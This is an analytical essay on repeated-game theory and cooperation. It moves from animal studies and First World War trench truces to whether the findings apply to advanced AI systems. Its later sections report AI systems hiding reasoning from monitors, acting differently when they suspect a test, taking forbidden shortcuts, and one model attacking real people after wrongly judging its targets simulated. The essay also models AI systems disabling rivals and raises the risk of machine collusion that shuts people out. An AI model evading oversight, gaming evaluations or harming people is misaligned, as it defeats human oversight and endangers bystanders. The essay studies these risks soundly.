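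Experiments with laboratory animals have had mixed results. Stevens and Stephens (2004) controlled how much food captive blue jays received for each pair of choices and found little cooperation under Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. In another experiment, jays learned to cooperate when doing so earned them more food whatever the partner did. Rats in similar experiments often ended up defecting. Where they cooperated in almost half the rounds, their moves fitted neither Tit for Tat nor win-stay lose-shift.

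Rats do better when the task is to give food to a partner. In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021), each rat met four partners on successive days, some helpful and some not. On the fifth day it could provide food for one of them, and the amount it provided closely matched the help that partner had given.

Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, argues that reciprocity seems rare mainly because biologists came to define it as Tit for Tat in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the older and broader definition, an animal reciprocates if it adjusts its help to what it gets back. Reef fish abandon or chase cleaner fish that bite them instead of removing parasites, and plants cut off resources to root bacteria that supply nothing in return. Citing a 2011 review by Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary, Carter says biologists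 became less interested in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the theory was hard to apply to real animals. Heains that those who call reciprocity rare and those who call it common disagree more about words than about behaviour. Neither side has found Tit for Tat to be a widespread rule in nature.

This is partly because animals have options the game leaves out. They can look for another partner, vary how much they help, or help a partner that then benefits them just by pursuing its own interests.

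Game theory has been more successful in explaining when animals fight. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed that animals limit their aggression because opponents would retaliate against dangerous attacks. Leimar and McNamara conclude that retaliation is not the crucial factor, and that it matters more how much future reproduction an animal risks by fighting, compared with what it can win now. Maynard Smith and Price's approach led to this prediction about incentives, which has held up although their original explanation has not. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, because only one can inherit the colony and the loser has no other chance to reproduce. Among fig wasps, males injure one another more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig.

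### Truces in the trenches

The most famous historical application of repeated-game theory is a chapter in Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In it, Axelrod tries to explain why enemy soldiers in many parts of the Western Front held their fire or deliberately shot to miss, against their commanders' wishes. The sociologist Tony Ashworth had documented this "live and let live" system from diaries, letters and interviews.

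Axelrod treated two opposing battalions in the trenches of the First World War as the players. Each side gained in the short run by harming the enemy, whether or not the enemy was shooting, because weakening the enemy would help if a major battle followed. But both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual shooting, which makes the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. In most wars, units move on after a fight, but in the trenches the same units faced each other for long periods, so each could retaliate.

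Much of the evidence on the trench truces fits the predictions. One soldier remarked that it would be easy to shell the enemy's ration wagons, but that the enemy would then do the same. German snipers showed their accuracy by shooting holes in cottage walls. When battalions changed places, about every eight days, the departing soldiers explained the local truce to their replacements. The truces collapsed when headquarters began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. Commanders could not tell whether a soldier was aiming to miss, but nobody could fake a raid, because it produced either prisoners or casualties.

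Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, reply that Ashworth's history explains the truces and that the game adds nothing to it. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. The game does not explain why most of the front kept fighting. Ashworth's explanation is that truces formed overwhelmingly between non-elite units, which had different attitudes and incentives from elite ones. Soldiers also broke truces often, and the other side commonly fired back two or three shots for each one. Tit for Tat would fire back only one, and two players who both used it without error would never break a truce. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, likewise argues that recurring attacks followed by limited retaliation do not fit an equilibrium between Tit for Tat players.

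Adding mistakes to the model would account for some of the breaches, since a battalion could not control every hothead or gunner. Tit for Tat would still fit poorly, because it turns a single mistake into a long exchange of retaliation. Axelrod suggested that retaliation died down because many shots missed and the side that started it did not escalate further. He also acknowledged that the soldiers developed rituals and a sense of moral obligation that his theory left out. The repeated game has other equilibria in which harsher punishment is followed by peace. But the folk theorem also allows constant fighting, so it cannot explain why a truce formed in one place and not in another.

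A more basic objection is that the soldiers may not have been in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Methodology as ideology*, Gelman (2008) argues that holding fire reduced a soldier's own immediate risk. If so, restraint was in his interest even without future retaliation. In a later post on Good Authority, Gelman credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making this point in 1986.

Both accounts could be right about different weapons. A rifleman who fires may expose himself, whereas artillery was much less vulnerable to retaliation, as Axelrod noted. The remark about ration wagons suggests soldiers saw some attacks as tempting and held back because of the likely response. But Axelrod's whole explanation depends on his payoffs, which he argued for in a single paragraph and did not measure.

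### Possibility, attention and Tit for Tat's fame

Even if the model does not explain the truces, a defender of the model can still say it shows that cooperation is possible among selfish players. Enemies can cooperate without friendship, a formal agreement or anyone to enforce one, provided they expect to keep meeting. Showing that this is possible does not require showing how often it happens. A model can also help researchers decide what to check, such as whether the players will meet again and whether they can observe each other's actions.

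Northcott and Alexandrova accept that models sometimes help in this second way, but they argue that the game did not do so for the trench truces. The soldiers already understood reciprocity, and many foresaw that raids would end the truces. One wrote a story in which the two sides satisfy headquarters by handing over a dead body in place of a real raid. Northcott and Alexandrova also think the game drew attention away from how truces began, why they were absent from most of the front and how soldiers contained breaches. Anyone trying to encourage cooperation elsewhere would need to know these things.

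The game theorist Ken Binmore, in a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, points out that game theorists had known since the 1950s that cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game, so Axelrod's proof that cooperation is possible was not new. Binmore credits Axelrod with turning theorists' attention to how evolution selects among the many equilibria. That contribution does not depend on Tit for Tat being a good strategy.

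Binmore thinks Tit for Tat's reputation became a "bubble". One science writer had claimed that it was the only strategy known to resist every invader. In Axelrod's simulation of evolution among the tournament entries, Tit for Tat became the most common survivor. But when the economist Bruce Linster repeated the simulation, Tit for Tat made up only a little more than a sixth of the final population. Across all possible starting mixtures of the same entries, it ended up the most common strategy only about a quarter of the time. When Linster started with the 26 simplest strategies, Grim usually ended up with more than half the population. Rapoport and colleagues later came to a similar conclusion about the tournaments themselves.

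Binmore also objects that Tit for Tat begins by cooperating, while the armies began by fighting. Using it to explain how enemies came to trust each other assumes what needs explaining.

Binmore expected evolution to favour strategies that begin by trying to exploit the opponent. Such strategies won out in much longer simulations by Daniel Probst. The simplest of them is win-stay lose-shift with an opening defection, but people rarely use win-stay lose-shift. Probst's simulations therefore predicted real players' strategies no better than Axelrod's did.

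Predictions about the direction of change have a much better record. Experienced players cooperate more when future rounds are more likely and when they lose less by cooperating with someone who defects. Animals fight more dangerously when they have less to lose. The German petrol station data also fit the predictions, since margins rose only where competing sellers had both adopted pricing software.

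These predictions succeeded where researchers knew the incentives or could estimate them. Experimenters set the payoffs in the laboratory, and biologists could count the female wasps emerging from a fig. Scholars still disagree about whether a soldier in the trenches gained anything by shooting first. Until they settle that, they cannot use the theory to predict even whether a change in conditions would make cooperation more or less likely.

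## Whether the findings transfer to far more capable systems

Nobody can yet measure what a far more capable AI system would gain by attacking a rival or leaving it alone, so anyone who applies repeated-game results to such systems has to assume that their situation will resemble the games. In most of the games, the players meet many times, are about equally powerful, survive each other's retaliation, and see each other's strategies only through their moves. Most also have fixed payoffs, which the players usually know.

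Any of these assumptions might fail for advanced systems, and the effect on conflict depends on which one fails. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

### Attacks that end the game

A player that defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma faces the same opponent in the next round. Even in Gathering, a player hit by the beam comes back after a fixed time. An advanced system might be able to disable a rival permanently, for instance by taking over its computers, so that the rival could not retaliate.

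Suppose two systems cooperate for 3 points a round each, and one of them can try to disable the other. If the attempt succeeds, the attacker earns 5 points in every round from then on. If it fails, the two defect against each other for good and earn 1 point each. With a chance of success s, the two options are worth

attacking: (1 + 4s)/(1 − δ), and cooperating: 3/(1 − δ).

Attacking is better whenever its chance of success, s, is above 1/2, whatever the value of delta. Patience made cooperation possible in the ordinary game, but it has no effect here because the gain from a successful attack lasts as long as the gain from cooperation. Patience can even favour attacking. If the attacker loses 10 points once by making the attempt and succeeds 75 percent of the time, it averages 4 points a round afterwards, 1 more than by cooperating, and makes up that loss only if delta is above 0.9.

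A system that suspects its partner might attack needs a lower chance of success to make its own attack worthwhile. At a delta of 0.9, cooperating with a partner that will never attack is worth 30 points, while attempting an attack with a 40 percent chance of success is worth 26, so the system should cooperate. But suppose the partner has a 5 percent chance of attacking successfully before each later round, which would leave its victim with nothing. Cooperation is then worth only 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 20.7 points, and the same attempt becomes worthwhile. Two systems that would both prefer peace could therefore attack because each fears the other will.

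Greater capability could also restore deterrence. A system that keeps copies of itself in many places might survive any attack and retaliate, so the interaction would again resemble an ordinary repeated game.

Unequal power doesn't rule out cooperation either. The folk theorem requires only that each player gets more than it could secure by itself. A system that could secure 3.5 points a round by fighting would reject a deal that gave both sides 3 points each. It might accept one that gave it 4 points and its weaker partner 1.5, which would keep the peace on terms that were bad for the weaker side.

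Changes in power are more dangerous. Imagine that systems A and B can either divide 10 units each round or fight once, which wastes 2 units in that round and every later one and gives the winner the other 8. Today each would win half the time, so fighting now gives A an average of 4 units a round, or 40 in total at a delta of 0.9. By the next round, B will have grown stronger, and A would win only 20 percent of the time. A could then expect just 1.6 units a round from fighting, so B would have no reason to offer it more. Even if B gives A all 10 units today, A expects only 10 + 9 × 1.6 = 24.4 units from waiting. A therefore attacks now, although an equal split in every round would give each of them 50.

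An agent that is growing more powerful cannot guarantee how it will act once it is stronger. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls this a commitment problem, meaning an inability to make credible promises or threats. It suggests that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power. AI systems whose abilities grow within months could face such shifts often.

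### Commitment, inspection and new options

If B could make a binding promise to keep dividing the units equally, A would have no reason to attack. Dafoe and colleagues explain that a player can even solve a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma by making a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does. The other player then cooperates, because cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. A promise to cooperate unconditionally would fail, because the other player could get 5 points by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues consider one-sided conditional promises hard to construct, and note that most conditional commitments in society may need everyone's consent, as contracts do.

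The same ability makes threats credible. In Chicken, with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player that irrevocably commits to driving straight before the other has decided gets 4 points and leaves the other with 1. Each player therefore wants to commit first, but thinking faster does not help two systems that are equally fast. If each must decide without seeing the other's choice, in one equilibrium each commits half the time and they crash in a quarter of their games.

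Dafoe and colleagues cite a prominent argument from political science that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they lack information or cannot make commitments. Inspection addresses the lack of information. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains only the commitment problem, since both players know everything about the game, so experiments with it leave out one of the main explanations for war.

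A bargaining example shows how missing information leads to fighting. Agent A can offer agent B part of 10 units. If B refuses, they fight, which destroys 2 units, and the winner takes the remaining 8. B is equally likely to be strong, with a 75 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 25 percent chance. A strong B expects 6 units from fighting and a weak B expects 2. If A offers 6, B always accepts and A keeps 4. If A offers 2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 8, while a strong B fights and leaves A with 2 on average. The low offer gives A an average of 5, so A makes it, and they fight half the time. A strong B can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement. If A could inspect B, it would avoid a fight with a strong B by offering 6 units and keeping 4.

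Letting players read each other's code can also sustain cooperation without repeated play. Suppose each player in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that can read the other player's program. A player could submit one that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 3 points each, and neither could get more than 1 by submitting something else. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). This program has the same weakness as the handshakes in the evolutionary simulations, because two versions that differ by a single irrelevant character will defect against each other. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as in the repeated game.

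It is uncertain whether advanced systems could inspect each other reliably, and even their developers are finding them harder to inspect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening. One of those properties is that models write out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A rival that could read only a system's written reasoning would miss this thinking.

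Capable systems might also change the game by adding moves or altering payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification that sorts two-player games with two moves each into 144 types by how the players rank the outcomes. The players have some common interest in the great majority of these types. Even where they have almost none, a new move that lets one player give something up to benefit the other can create some. More options therefore often mean more possible deals, but new options can also include disabling a rival or making threats.

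### The case for transfer and the case against

Some results do not depend on the players being simple. In the first example above, an attack with a 60 percent chance of success is worthwhile for any system that values the points as stated, however it reasons. The thresholds for delta apply just as generally, and the proof that newcomers can lead a population away from any equilibrium covers strategies of every complexity. If more capable systems pursue their goals more consistently than present ones, predictions based on incentives should fit them better, provided the incentives are known.

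Today's agents may also shape later ones, because developers reuse training methods and data and sometimes build a new model from an old one. Weis and colleagues got cooperation from ordinary reward learning with a mixture of partners, and a developer could try the same mixture at a much larger scale.

Early agents could also influence later ones through convention. Dafoe and colleagues point out that much cooperation relies on vocabularies, norms and protocols inherited from the past, and they want to avoid locking in a bad equilibrium as AI systems spread. This fits the theory of games with many equilibria, in which whatever the first agents settle on gives later agents a reason to do the same. The habits of today's agents would then affect how later agents behave, even if those habits were poor evidence of what advanced agents would do without that history.

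The main reason to doubt that the findings transfer is that small changes in design reversed many of them. Noise, the number of players, the regrowth of apples and the mix of learning speeds each determined whether some group of agents cooperated. The evidence from people and animals is firmer, at least on the direction in which incentives change behavior. But Dafoe and colleagues expect that cooperation between machines may work quite differently from cooperation between people, with faster communication, quicker strategic responses and closer adherence to rational choice.

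Greater capability does not affect cooperation consistently, so results from weaker agents cannot be extrapolated to stronger ones. Larger networks led to more fighting in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, and reasoning models acted selfishly in some experiments and for the group in others. In theory, too, cooperation sometimes depends on the players' limitations. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that players restricted to small finite state machines may be able to cooperate in equilibrium even when the game has a fixed last round, because a machine with too few states cannot count to the last round. A larger machine can, so the usual argument for defecting in every round applies to it.

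Dafoe and colleagues describe a similar limit on reasoning about other minds. The same argument works only if each player knows that the other knows the game's length, and so on for at least as many steps as there are rounds, so players who reason less deeply can keep cooperating. These examples need a known last round, which few real conflicts have, but they show that cooperation that is stable among simple agents can disappear when the agents become more capable.

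In other cases, greater capability should help. Agents stuck in a bad equilibrium have no experience of a better one, so they have to imagine it or find it by chance. Dafoe and colleagues think agents that can reason about strategies may find cooperative equilibria much faster than they would by trial and error.

### How much one result should change a belief

Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to the claim that advanced agents would avoid conflict, and then reads about an experiment in which agents cooperated. The effect on their belief should depend on how likely this result was if the claim is true, compared with how likely it was if the claim is false. Say the two figures are 60 percent and 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the new belief is

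(0.6 × 0.5)/(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30/0.55, or about 55 percent.

If the agents had fought instead, the belief would have fallen to about 44 percent.

If the designers could have produced either result by adjusting a few settings, and nothing about advanced agents influenced the settings they chose, then the result was equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The belief should therefore stay at 50 percent, even if the designers ran the experiment fifty thousand times.

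A finding that holds across many designs can be much stronger evidence. Ten independent experiments like the first, all ending in cooperation, would raise the belief from 50 to 86 percent, because each multiplies the odds by 60/50, or 1.2. But the experiments might share a feature that guarantees cooperation whatever advanced agents are like, such as opponents that always survive to retaliate. The table shows how much difference this possibility makes.

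| Chance that a shared feature guarantees cooperation | Belief after ten cooperative results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 20% | 50.5% |

The belief drops so sharply because, without a shared feature, ten cooperative results in a row would occur only 0.6 percent of the time even if the claim is true. A shared feature with a 1 percent chance of existing is therefore a serious rival explanation.

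The variety of the experiments matters more than their number. Hand-written programs, evolved strategies, reward learners and language models choose their moves in very different ways, yet cooperation depended heavily on who else was playing in all four cases. A single flaw is unlikely to explain that. This is a reason to think that advanced agents' partners would affect whether they fight, which is a different claim from the one in the example, and it leaves open how often they would fight.

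### Models that suspect a test

Language models raise a further problem because they can recognise when they are in an experiment. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the institute's latest findings on oversight. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the American level within a few months.

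A model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently, so researchers also need to know whether the suspicion changes its behavior. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect.

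Two other pieces of evidence point in opposite directions. The first is another forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

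The second comes from OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, in opposite directions for correct and false descriptions.

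This last result is especially relevant to repeated games. A model may take a prompt with a table of payoffs as a test of arithmetic, strategic skill or kindness, and play differently depending on which it assumes. That could be why GPT-4o attacked much less often when Masumori and Ikegami's prompt described the situation as a game.

If models behave better when they suspect a test, cooperation in an experiment is much weaker evidence of their inclinations than it seems. Suppose a model inclined to avoid conflict cooperates in 90 percent of tests, and a model inclined towards conflict cooperates in 30 percent. An observer who thinks the two kinds equally likely, and then sees a model cooperate in one test, should be 75 percent confident that it is the first kind. But if the second kind recognises 96 percent of tests and imitates the first kind in those, it cooperates in about 88 percent of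 tests overall, and the observer should be only 51 percent confident.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour, although a harmless model might also attack if it believed that nobody real would suffer. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks its surroundings are simulated. The same should apply when a language model attacks another agent in a game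 and remarks that it is only a game.

Q-learners and evolved strategies cannot suspect that they are being tested, so this problem does not affect their behaviour. But they resemble advanced systems far less than language models do.

### What the research is for

For many people who build on this research, predicting what AI systems will do is at most a secondary aim. Dafoe and colleagues want developers to equip AI systems with the skills that cooperation requires, such as understanding others, communicating honestly and making commitments. They hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in these skills tend to leave the world better off. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and that any accompanying gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train. They extend the second argument to destructive abilities, on the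 grounds that leaders with nuclear weapons have held back from attacking one another.

That extension assumes that each side can still retaliate after an attack. In the first example above, if both systems have a better chance of disabling the other, attacking becomes more attractive to both, so the gains do not cancel. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything.

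Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), examines possible causes of catastrophic conflict between advanced systems, including threats, private information and promises that nobody can trust. It includes experiments with present-day learning agents alongside work on bargaining and the theory of rational choice. Hammond and colleagues also list commitment problems among the sources of risk from groups of AI agents. Both programmes call for work on features that the standard repeated games leave out, which partly answers the objection that those games are too simple.

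The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch is more sceptical. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch expected multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly to help companies deploy fleets of machines that interact very quickly. Critch saw more promise in research on cooperation between agents trained separately in competitive settings, since it might prevent conflicts that would harm human bystanders. But Critch warned that even this research could help machines cooperate with one another and shut people out.

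Dafoe and colleagues recognise this danger and give price-fixing by algorithms as an example. They suggest prioritising tools that help cooperation more than coercion, and think contracts may be one such tool because every party has to agree to them. This only partly answers Critch, because two sellers can sign a contract to keep prices high without the buyers' consent.

An older criticism comes from *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2007), in which Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager complained that researchers often studied whether learning methods reach an equilibrium without explaining why that mattered. They distinguished several possible aims for the field, including calculating equilibria, describing how real agents learn and designing agents that do well. Du and colleagues respond that the field has more than one purpose. Some researchers want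 to maximise a team's joint reward, while others want agents with different interests to find common ground.

Both of these purposes concern building agents, and an experiment can serve them without predicting anything. A training method that makes agents cooperate is useful to a developer who wants cooperation and can apply it, whatever other developers' systems would do. Someone who cites the same experiment as a forecast needs a reason to think that developers will train advanced systems in a similar way, and that the cooperation would last once those systems could disable one another.
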